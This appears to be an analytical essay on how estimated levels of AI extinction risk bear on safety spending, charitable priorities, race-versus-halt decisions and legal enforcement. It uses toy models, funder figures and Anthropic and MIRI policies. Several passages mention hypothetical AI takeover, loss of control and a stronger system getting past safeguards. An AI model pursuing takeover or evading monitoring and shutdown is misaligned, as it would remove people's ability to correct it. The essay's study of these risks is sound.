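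Lashkari doubts that one can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. If a measure works by slowing AI down, the delayed benefits count against it, as well as the money spent.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on its own AI, other countries might take more risk in response, which could undo some of the reduction in risk. They might also let the United States pay, since a lower risk of extinction benefits everyone.

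Chevalier looks at asteroids to see what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. She roughly estimates that about \$3 billion of American spending halved the risk that an asteroid would devastate the country, saving about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. That is \$0.75 million per life, a tenth of the \$7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. If a life is valued at \$0.75 million, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk from AI by 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%.

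The low spending on asteroid defence may mean that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier thinks it could equally mean that they have trouble judging small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so indifference is probably not the explanation. *The Paradox of Doom* suggests that acknowledging a risk of extinction is also an obstacle, because it makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay now for a safer future.

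### What the world spends

Spending on AI safety has grown fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate of \$10–50 million for 2020. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, puts worldwide spending in 2024 at a little over \$100 million. That is 0.03% of \$300 billion, which was Jones's 1% of GDP at the time. The 2024 estimate must use a narrow definition of safety work, because the largest funder alone reports more for that year.

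Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed \$168 million in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit over \$1 billion in 2026. The mid-2026 estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly \$550 million from philanthropic funders in 2025 and \$1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some double counting and leave out company and government spending.

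One percent of American GDP is now \$310 billion a year, and even \$1.8 billion is only about 0.6% of that. But the field probably couldn't absorb 170 times as much money at anything like the present rate of return. Coefficient Giving says the main thing holding it back is staff time, and that organisations need time to hire and expand. In his August slides, Jones calls \$100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. That is still more than 50 times current philanthropic spending.

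If the US government paid the whole \$1.8 billion and counted only American lives, valued at \$10 million each, it would break even by lowering the risk by about 0.00005 percentage points. That is 1/19,000 of a 1% risk, or 1/190 of a 0.01% risk. Almost anyone who thinks safety work does some good should therefore support spending at least this much, whatever their estimate of the risk. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should usually disagree about whether to spend \$310 billion a year.

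## How the level of risk divides charitable money between AI and other causes

A donor with a fixed sum has to decide whether an extra dollar does more good in AI safety, pandemic prevention or malaria treatment. Coefficient Giving created a method for such comparisons, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, turned it into a formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The formula multiplies three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money or staff the problem already has.

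For a risk of extinction, scale is the risk level $P$ times the value $V$ of what extinction would destroy. If the current budget is $B$ dollars, and doubling it would remove a share $s$ of the risk, an extra dollar removes about $s/B$ of the risk. The good it does is

$$P \times \frac{s}{B} \times V.$$

$V$ is the same for any two causes of extinction, so it cancels when comparing AI with pandemics. Suppose the risk is 10% from AI and 0.1% from pandemics. AI safety has a budget of \$1 billion, and doubling it would remove 1% of the AI risk. Pandemic prevention has \$100 million, and doubling it would remove 10% of the pandemic risk. An extra \$1 million then lowers either risk by 0.0001 percentage points, so the two causes are equally good uses of the money even though the AI risk is a hundred times larger.

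80,000 Hours does the same calculation using points, with two points representing a factor of ten. AI scores 16 for scale and pandemics score 12, but pandemics score two points higher than AI on both solvability and neglectedness, so each cause totals 24.

In reality, pandemic prevention isn't that neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropic spending on it at \$1 billion, against roughly \$1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026. With these budgets and the same guesses about solvability, an extra dollar does more good in AI safety if the AI risk is above 1.8%. This break-even probability lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%. If the AI risk were 10%, doubling the pandemic budget would have to remove 56% of the pandemic risk for an extra dollar there to do as much good as one in AI safety. That is a lot to expect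 from one doubling, even though 80,000 Hours considers pandemics unusually solvable because governments could test waste water for new germs and stockpile protective equipment.

Solvability is the hardest factor to estimate, though it probably varies less than the others. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) argues that among problems that seem at all tractable, solvability often varies by no more than a factor of 100. If doubling the effort on a problem could nearly solve it, it would be unlikely to stay both large and neglected. A difference in solvability alone could therefore offset at most about a hundredfold difference in scale.

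Donors as a group shouldn't give everything to the better cause, because its best opportunities run out. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of a cause's budget probably achieves about as much as the one before. If so, the best budgets are in proportion to risk times solvability ($P \times s$). Suppose the risk from pandemics is 0.1% and they are ten times as solvable as AI. Then AI should get 91% of the combined budget if its risk is 10%, half if it is 1%, and 9% if it is 0.1%.

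### Malaria and farm animals

When the alternative is malaria treatment, the comparison depends on the value of what is at stake in an AI catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for \$3,000, or 333 lives for \$1 million. Suppose again that doubling the \$1.8 billion for AI safety would remove 1% of the risk. Counting only people now alive, \$1 million for AI safety would then save about 4,600 lives in expectation if the risk is 10%, but only about 170 if it is 0.38%. The two causes save the same number of lives per dollar at a risk of 0.73%. Counting years of life instead raises this break-even point to about 1.1%, because a child saved from malaria might gain 60 years, while the average victim of extinction would lose 40.

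On these numbers, harsimony's rule that a 1% risk is enough to put AI first is roughly right. But if doubling the budget removed only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even risk would be 7.3%, and malaria treatment would be the better choice on many published estimates, which fall below that. On the impersonal view, the break-even risk could be far lower. 80,000 Hours scores removing a 1% risk of extinction as highly as ending extreme poverty, though it calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

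The risk level matters less when AI safety is compared with farm animal charities. One campaign against caged eggs cost about \$85 million and has spared around a billion chickens from cages, or 12 million chickens per \$1 million. At an AI risk of 3%, \$1 million spent on AI safety would save about 1,370 human lives. AI safety is then the better choice for anyone who thinks saving one human life matters more than keeping 8,600 chickens out of cages. At a risk of 0.3%, the threshold rises to 86,000 chickens. People's views on how much a chicken's suffering matters surely differ by more than this factor of ten, so those views will usually decide the choice.

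### When a higher risk makes effort less useful

The formula assumes that effort removes a fixed share of the risk, but effort might instead change the *odds* by a fixed factor. The odds of catastrophe are $p/(1-p)$, so a 20% risk means odds of one to four. A breakthrough that halved the odds would cut a 20% risk to 11%, but a 99% risk only to 98%.

One reason to expect this pattern is that safety research may have to reach some unknown standard to prevent a catastrophe. At a risk of 50%, current research is about as likely to meet the standard as to miss it, so a little more could easily make the difference. At 1% the research is almost certainly good enough already, and at 99% it almost certainly falls far short. If uncertainty about the standard follows a logistic distribution, which is shaped much like a bell curve, each unit of extra quality changes the odds of catastrophe by the same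 factor.

Cutting the odds by a small share $\varepsilon$ lowers the risk by about

$$\varepsilon \times p(1-p).$$

Cutting the odds by a small fixed share moves the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed step. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that log-odds stretch out the probabilities near zero and one, so the same step changes the probability less there. The change in probability is approximately the step multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%.

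The table shows how many lives \$1 million would save in expectation if \$1.8 billion removed 1% of the risk, or cut the odds by 1%. The same \$1 million spent on malaria treatment would save 333 lives.

| AI risk | Lives saved if money removes a fixed share of the risk | Lives saved if money cuts the odds by a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 173 | 172 |
| 1% | 456 | 451 |
| 10% | 4,560 | 4,100 |
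| 50% | 22,800 | 11,400 |
| 90% | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| 99% | 45,100 | 451 |

For risks up to about 10%, the two assumptions give nearly the same answer, so most donors needn't choose between them. The choice matters to someone whose estimate is very high. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that when the odds are bad enough, doubling humanity's chances only takes them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested measuring progress in log-odds to keep people motivated. This may help morale, but it is a poor guide for dividing money between causes, because the same step in log-odds saves 250 times fewer lives at a risk of 99.9% than at 50%.

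However, if the two risks are independent and survival is what counts, AI work's advantage over pandemic prevention keeps growing in proportion to $p$, even when $p$ is very high. If AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future only in the other 10% of cases. But the factor $1-p$ reduces the value of both kinds of work, so it cancels out of the comparison.

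A single overall probability can also mislead a donor. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to two theories, one on which the risk is 1% and one on which it is 99%. The overall probability is 50%, but the same change in the odds does only 1/25 as much good as it would if the risk were 50% on both theories. If the risk is instead 50% on one theory and 99% on the other, about 96% of the benefit comes from cases where the 50% theory is true, so the donor should mostly fund projects that would work in those cases.

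### Thorstad's argument and the time of perils

For donors who care about future generations, the level of risk in later centuries matters too. In Thorstad's simple model, where every century is equally risky, removing a given share of this century's risk is worth the same at any risk level, and never more than one extra century of human life.

A century of life for 8.2 billion people is 820 billion years of life, while \$1.8 billion spent on malaria treatment buys about 36 million years. The choice in this model then depends entirely on how much extinction risk the same money could remove. Spending it on extinction risk is better if it removes more than about 1/23,000 of this century's total risk.

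If each century is better than the last, a high risk makes safety work *less* valuable. *High risk, low reward* supposes that the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much as the present century if it is 0.2%. The value is lower at 20% because humanity would probably not survive to enjoy the later, better centuries.

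The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop. Suppose the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries with a risk of $r$ in each, and a future that begins safely after it is worth $V_{\text{safe}}$. Removing a share $f$ of this century's risk is then worth roughly

$$f \times r(1-r)^{N-1} \times V_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the danger lasts one century, safety work becomes more valuable as the risk rises. If it lasts two, the value follows the $p(1-p)$ curve and peaks at a risk of 50%. For a danger lasting $N$ centuries, the value peaks at a risk of $1/N$, which is 10% for ten centuries.

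In Thorstad's example, the risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 times as much as the present century if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 times if it lasts ten and 0.1 times if it lasts 50. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time they have.

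Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that the risk will fall because humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad's main objection is that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

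These objections leave out the most relevant possibility, that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Thorstad sets it aside as too large a subject for his paper, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* says this puts "a big asterisk" on his argument. If superintelligence arrives this century and either destroys humanity or protects it from other dangers, $N$ is one and higher risk makes safety work more valuable. The same essay argues that humanity could also have a long future by settling many worlds, even if only a minority of them survived, though settling space might create new dangers.

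The time of perils can also matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it never falls. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 present centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or 1.7 on average. This is 17 times its value if the risk were certain never to fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if safety work were 100 times less valuable than its supporters think, its expected value would still be far greater than that of short-term causes.

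But the 1% is a guess, and if the chance were one in 100,000, the time of perils would add almost nothing. Donors who rely on the value of the distant future should therefore put more effort into estimating whether the risk will fall than whether it is now 10% or 20%. Donors who prefer AI safety to malaria treatment even when counting only people now alive don't need to settle whether the risk will fall.

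### Surviving or flourishing

Money for the long-term future could also go towards making that future better if humanity survives. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. "Surviving" means avoiding any outcome that locks in a future of almost no value, including an AI takeover. MacAskill calls the second factor "flourishing" and measures it as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

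MacAskill's example has an 80% chance of survival and a flourishing of only 10%. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible without making survival any likelier would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If $p$ is the risk of not surviving and $F$ is flourishing, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{1-F}{F}.$$

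If $F$ is 10%, flourishing has 81 times the scale of survival at a risk of 10%, nine times at 50%, and the same scale at 90%. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill accepts that the argument requires a risk below 90% and gets much weaker as the risk rises.

The comparison depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. In a supplement written with the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. He is least sure about tractability and claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority. If the factors cancel exactly, the break-even risk is 90%. If a dollar spent on flourishing removes a tenth as large a share of the problem as a dollar spent on survival, the break-even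 risk is 47%. If it removes a hundredth as large a share, the break-even risk is about 8%, and a donor would favor flourishing at a 5% risk and survival at a 20% risk.

The supplement also argues that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and a flourishing of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a flourishing of 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is then 95% likely to be in the badly run world. The future they save has an expected flourishing of 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what that average implies.

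One commenter replied that solving alignment would probably bring nearly the best possible future, while failing to solve it would kill everyone. If so, flourishing is already high in the worlds where humanity survives, and work on it would add little. The 10% figure also depends on a judgment about what makes a future good. Someone who thinks that a world without poverty or disease would be 90% as good as the best one, and expects survivors to achieve it, would find survival more than twice as important as flourishing at a risk of 20%. MacAskill deliberately leaves out ordinary reasons for preventing a catastrophe, such as not wanting one's family to die, and these would also favour work on survival.

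### What funders and advisers do

The organisations that influence where the money goes rarely give a probability. 80,000 Hours (2026) considers the dangers from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" and would change its focus if it stopped believing this, but its strategy gives no figure for the risk. The organisation uses expected value without taking the calculations literally. It has ranked AI first since 2016. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives solvability as one reason for its decision to concentrate on AI, since there is a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms are in place.

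Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on global health, animal welfare and AI, has built a model to compare the cost-effectiveness of different causes. The model assumes that work on existential risk has no effect after the year 3023, which limits how much the distant future can count, whatever the probability of AI catastrophe. Even so, if the population stays stable, those thousand years would contain 25 times as many years of life as people now alive have left, at an average of 40 years each.

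Coefficient Giving has far more money to divide. In August 2026 it committed \$352 million to AI safety work, and it recently approved its largest AI safety grant, \$160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Its biosecurity grants grew from \$30 million in 2024 to more than \$150 million so far in 2026, and it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare.

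Coefficient Giving gave AI safety between five and seven times as much as biosecurity in each year from 2024 to 2026. That ratio would probably have grown more if it had sharply raised its estimate of AI risk relative to other dangers. The forecasts that put extinction risk by 2100 at 1.5% from AI and 0.05% from biological causes would imply a ratio of 30 to one, if the two problems were equally solvable and Coefficient Giving were the only funder. The lower ratio could mean its staff think biosecurity is more solvable or biological risk is higher than those forecasts, but they don't publish the estimates needed to tell.

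The reasons they give are that powerful AI may arrive sooner than they expected, that they are finding many good projects, and that organisations need time to grow before an expected surge in donations. A donor could accept all three reasons whether they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

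## At what level of risk to race, develop carefully or halt

A company or government able to build superintelligence can race to build it first, work more carefully and risk losing its lead, or try to get everyone to halt. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky describes two views of the problem that imply opposite actions.

In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people build powerful AI too hastily. The worst outcome is misaligned AI, and the next worst is a world where rival countries with very advanced technology fight for influence. People who hold this view want governments to trust each other more and investors to put less money into AI. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who builds powerful AI first, because that country or company will make many of the crucial decisions afterwards. People who hold this view want to speed up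 less authoritarian countries, or companies whose leaders they trust.

The weight each frame deserves depends on how large the risks are. It matters a great deal who wins the race if alignment is easy, because the winner will probably get what it wants, but it matters little if alignment is very hard, because the winner will probably lose control of what it builds. Karnofsky could not say which is closer to the truth. He cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the risk from alignment problems below 5% and others above 95%.

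He feared that people would overrate competition because helping the good guys win is more exciting than preventing an accident, people are too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up a favoured company can be lucrative. He also admitted that the frames don't always lead to the expected actions. For example, someone who cares mostly about caution might want one country to hurry now so that it has a big enough lead to slow down later.

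### Optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) added a middle case. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

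Anthropic expected to do the most good in intermediate scenarios, by finding safe ways to train powerful AI and spreading them. In a pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn others. If the situation were nearly that bad, the world might halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour by weaker systems is limited evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

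### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the best strategy can change twice as the risk rises. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Karnofsky or Anthropic.

Let a safe win by the developer cost 0 and a catastrophe cost 1. Racing guarantees that the developer wins, but with a probability of catastrophe $q$. Careful work halves that risk but lets a rival win half the time. The rival's risk is also $q$, and if the rival succeeds, the result is 0.3 as bad as a catastrophe. The expected cost of careful work is then

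$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac{q}{2} + \tfrac12\big(q + 0.3(1-q)\big) = 0.6q + 0.15.$$

Racing has an expected loss of $q$, so careful work is better when $q$ is above 37.5%. Suppose also that a halt would stop everyone and result in a loss of 0.45, because people would lose or postpone the benefits of AI. Careful work has a lower expected loss than a halt until $q$ reaches 50%. The developer should therefore race below 37.5%, work carefully between 37.5% and 50%, and support a halt above 50%.

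If the risk of catastrophe is low, developing carefully can reduce it only slightly, and the most likely effect of going slowly is that the rival wins the race. If the risk is high, it would still be large even if careful development halved it, and the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway.

The risk levels that separate racing, developing carefully and halting change a lot if a rival's success would be better or worse than assumed, or if a halt would have smaller or larger downsides.

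| Cost of the rival's success | Cost of a halt | Race | Work carefully | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Below 37.5% | 37.5–50% | Above 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | Below 17% | 17–57% | Above 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | Below 45% | Never | Above 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Below 37.5% | 37.5–75% | Above 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Below 30% | Never | Above 30% |

The middle range, where careful development is the best choice, disappears if the rival's success is more than about 0.41 times as bad as a catastrophe, or if a halt is less than 0.375 times as bad as one. The choice is then the same as whether to build at all, and the break-even probability of catastrophe equals the harm from a halt as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

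The loss from halting depends heavily on whether the halt is permanent. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, never building superintelligence leaves people with 40 years instead of 1,400, a loss of 0.97. The loss from careful work never exceeds 0.75 in the first version of the model, so careful work beats a permanent halt at any risk. But in the earlier example, a ten-year wait cut the risk from 50% to 10% and people could expect 990 years, a loss of only 0.29. At a 50% risk, the loss is 0.5 from racing and 0.45 from careful work, so a temporary halt that worked that well would clearly be best.

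The case for careful development in the middle range also depends on care reducing the risk. Suppose someone's 45% risk comes from a 45% chance that alignment is impossible and a 55% chance that there is no danger. Careful work then removes none of the risk and only gives the rival a better chance of winning. Its expected loss is 0.53, compared with 0.45 for either racing or halting. Someone whose 45% comes from an intermediate scenario, where care halves the risk, should work carefully, with an expected loss of 0.42. So two people with the same overall probability can need different strategies, which is a good reason for Anthropic's decision to make finding out which scenario we are in one of its top priorities.

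### When Anthropic says it would stop

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer includes an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

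Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own safety measures were at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

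The illustrative model also supports careful work in these situations. If Anthropic's lead were so large that careful work let a rival win only 10% of the time, careful work would be best at risks from about 6% to 81%. If the rival won half the time but had also halved its own risk, the range would be 26% to 71%. If careful work let the rival win three quarters of the time, and the rival took no care, careful work would not be best at any level of risk.

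If the developer halts while the rival carries on, the expected loss is $0.7q + 0.3$, which is higher than the expected loss from racing at any risk below 100%. A developer can therefore consistently want a global halt at a 60% risk and still refuse to stop unilaterally. Racing at that risk just because a global halt is unavailable would be inconsistent, however, because careful development has an expected loss of 0.51, compared with 0.6 for racing.

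The model assumes that a company's decision to stop has no effect on anyone else. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, thinks the effect on others could determine whether a company should stop. Speaking only for himself in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he wouldn't pause just because an AI was very capable if there was a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In cases between these two, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. Other companies and governments might take the warning seriously, or they might laugh at it and carry on.

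With the original inputs and a 60% risk, stopping alone must have more than about a 78% chance of bringing about a general halt to be better than working carefully. Few companies could be that confident of their influence.

Anthropic's chief executive has recently become slightly more cautious, but he still favours careful development over a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his announcement that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in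 a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that he has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Four scenarios from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that is far more pessimistic than Anthropic, had already asked for much the same thing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which doesn't speak for the whole institute, set out four ways countries might respond to advanced AI.

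In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and eventually use them, possibly for decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The team rated each scenario on four dangers:

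| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the team's judgments and don't include probabilities.

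The team prefers a halt because it regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. But its ratings would favour a halt even for someone who thought alignment was easy and gave every scenario a low risk of losing control, because the team rates a halt as at least as safe as each alternative on the other three dangers. To find a level of risk at which racing becomes the better choice, one also has to count the benefits of AI. The team lists "slow AI benefits" as a drawback of halting but doesn't weigh it against the dangers. The halt's low risk ratings also depend on the halt working, though the team accepts that it would be difficult to implement, and any treaty would need enforcing.

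The case for building an off switch is stronger than the case for using it now, because people can support having the option even if they disagree about the risk. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% would race in the first version of the illustrative model. Suppose they expect to learn in time whether the true risk is 5% or 80%, and think 5% is four times as likely. If a halt is possible, they can race at 5% and halt at 80%, for an average loss of 0.13. If it isn't, the best they can do at 80% is develop carefully, and the average loss is 0.166. The off switch is therefore worth as much to them as removing 3.6 percentage points of risk. It could still be a bad idea if it made a global dictatorship much more likely, though the team thinks careful design and shared enforcement can reduce that danger.

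### Reasons to expect survival

Another way to choose a strategy is to ask why humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four possible reasons, each calling for a different policy.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Safety work should then concentrate on ordinary accidents and social harms such as misinformation.
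- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. People who want this should prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve its goals. Governments and companies should pay for alignment research, and might also treat AI systems well so that the systems have less reason for conflict.
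- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect it and switch it off. Money should go to monitoring and shutdown methods.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success gets $0.5^4$, or about 6%. A 10% chance of success for each gives 66%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not the loss of political control to AI alone. They look ahead a few thousand years, so their figures aren't directly comparable with forecasts for this century.

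One of their examples is an "alignment fan" who gives the four stories, in the order above, success chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the probability of destruction 21.6%. Someone who gave them 40%, 50%, 20% and 10% would get the same figure but would be relying mostly on the two plateaus. It would make sense for the alignment fan to concentrate on alignment and for the other person to work towards a ban.

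The breakdown can also help someone decide where to put more effort. If the alignment fan could raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 60%, the probability of destruction would fall to 17.3%. Raising the chance of a successful ban from 20% to 30% would lower it only to 18.9%. Working on the ban would still be better if its ten-point increase were much easier to achieve.

Developing AI carefully can conflict with halting it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. They think supporters of a ban may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies liable after an accident over licences that try to prevent one. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since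 preventing one saves its victims and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

This line of thought is dangerous. An accident that killed 100,000 people would cause only as many deaths as the expected toll from about 0.0012 percentage points of extinction risk, so anyone who thought an accident would make a ban slightly more likely could use that sum to justify doing nothing to prevent the accident. The link between accidents and bans is also far too uncertain to support such a calculation. Cappelen and colleagues note that nobody was injured at Three Mile Island, yet the accident significantly affected the building of nuclear reactors, while air pollution kills about seven million people a year without a systematic ban on its causes. It seems much better to learn from near misses, which don't require anyone to die.

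### Problems with choosing a strategy by the level of risk

Yudkowsky makes the most basic objection, that the level of risk depends on what people do. Amodei makes the same point when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

Cut-offs are still useful, but this makes them easy to misread. In the illustrative model, $q$ is the risk *if the developer races*. Suppose that risk is 60%, so a halt is best. If the developer plans to work carefully, the total risk falls to 45%, including cases where the rival wins. A developer who compared that 45% with the cut-offs would wrongly conclude that careful work was best, because the 45% already assumes careful work, while the cut-offs apply to the risk from racing.

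Developers also disagree about the risk, and a general halt would require nearly all of them to stop. In the interview, Karnofsky denied that the race is a coordination problem in which everyone would slow down if the others did. He thinks many of the people racing don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He puts the odds of things going well at roughly even if humanity remains reckless, and he would accept a substantial delay to reduce the danger. He still works at a company that builds AI because he expects others to build it anyway. So people who estimate a high risk can bring about a halt only if they can persuade or compel the rest.

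Developers may also be tempted to choose the risk estimate that suits their plan. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front while setting a good example. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. They disagree partly about how much careful development reduces the risk. If it removed nine tenths of the risk instead of half, it would be the best option in the model at risks from 25% to 75%.

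A developer could get the answer it wanted without changing its estimate of the risk. At a 40% risk, the original inputs narrowly favour careful work, with an expected loss of 0.39 against 0.40 for racing. If the rival's success is 0.5 as bad as a catastrophe instead of 0.3, racing is best. If a halt is 0.35 as bad as a catastrophe instead of 0.45, halting is best. Nobody has measured either input, so outsiders would find it hard to dispute the developer's choice. As with risk thresholds, it would help if developers published their inputs and cut-offs before estimating the risk.

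## How the level of risk bears on enforcing a ban by force of law

Governments could use anything from a fine to an airstrike to enforce a halt on developers who think the risk is negligible. The more harm a measure does, the more risk it has to remove to be worthwhile.

Licences and fines are the mildest measures. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and keep their own safety commitments or pay a penalty. Such rules cost companies money, but a government can refund a fine it shouldn't have imposed.

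Seizing hardware takes people's property and stops any harmless work they were using it for. Monitoring citizens intrudes on many people who have done nothing wrong, and a later government could turn the same powers on its opponents. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews an older model bill with such powers, including hardware monitoring, criminal liability and emergency powers for a new regulator.

Sanctions hurt people who may have had no say in their country's AI policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a related tool, "trade throttling", to support a deal on the pace of AI. Military action kills people directly and can start a war that kills many more.

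The table uses invented numbers for these harms. It assumes that each measure removes a tenth of the risk remaining after the milder ones, and it includes only the 8.2 billion people now alive.

| Measure | Harm, in lives or the equivalent | Risk it must remove (percentage points) | Starting risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and fines | 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0012% |
| Seizing hardware | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.014% |
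| Monitoring citizens | 1 million | 0.012 | 0.15% |
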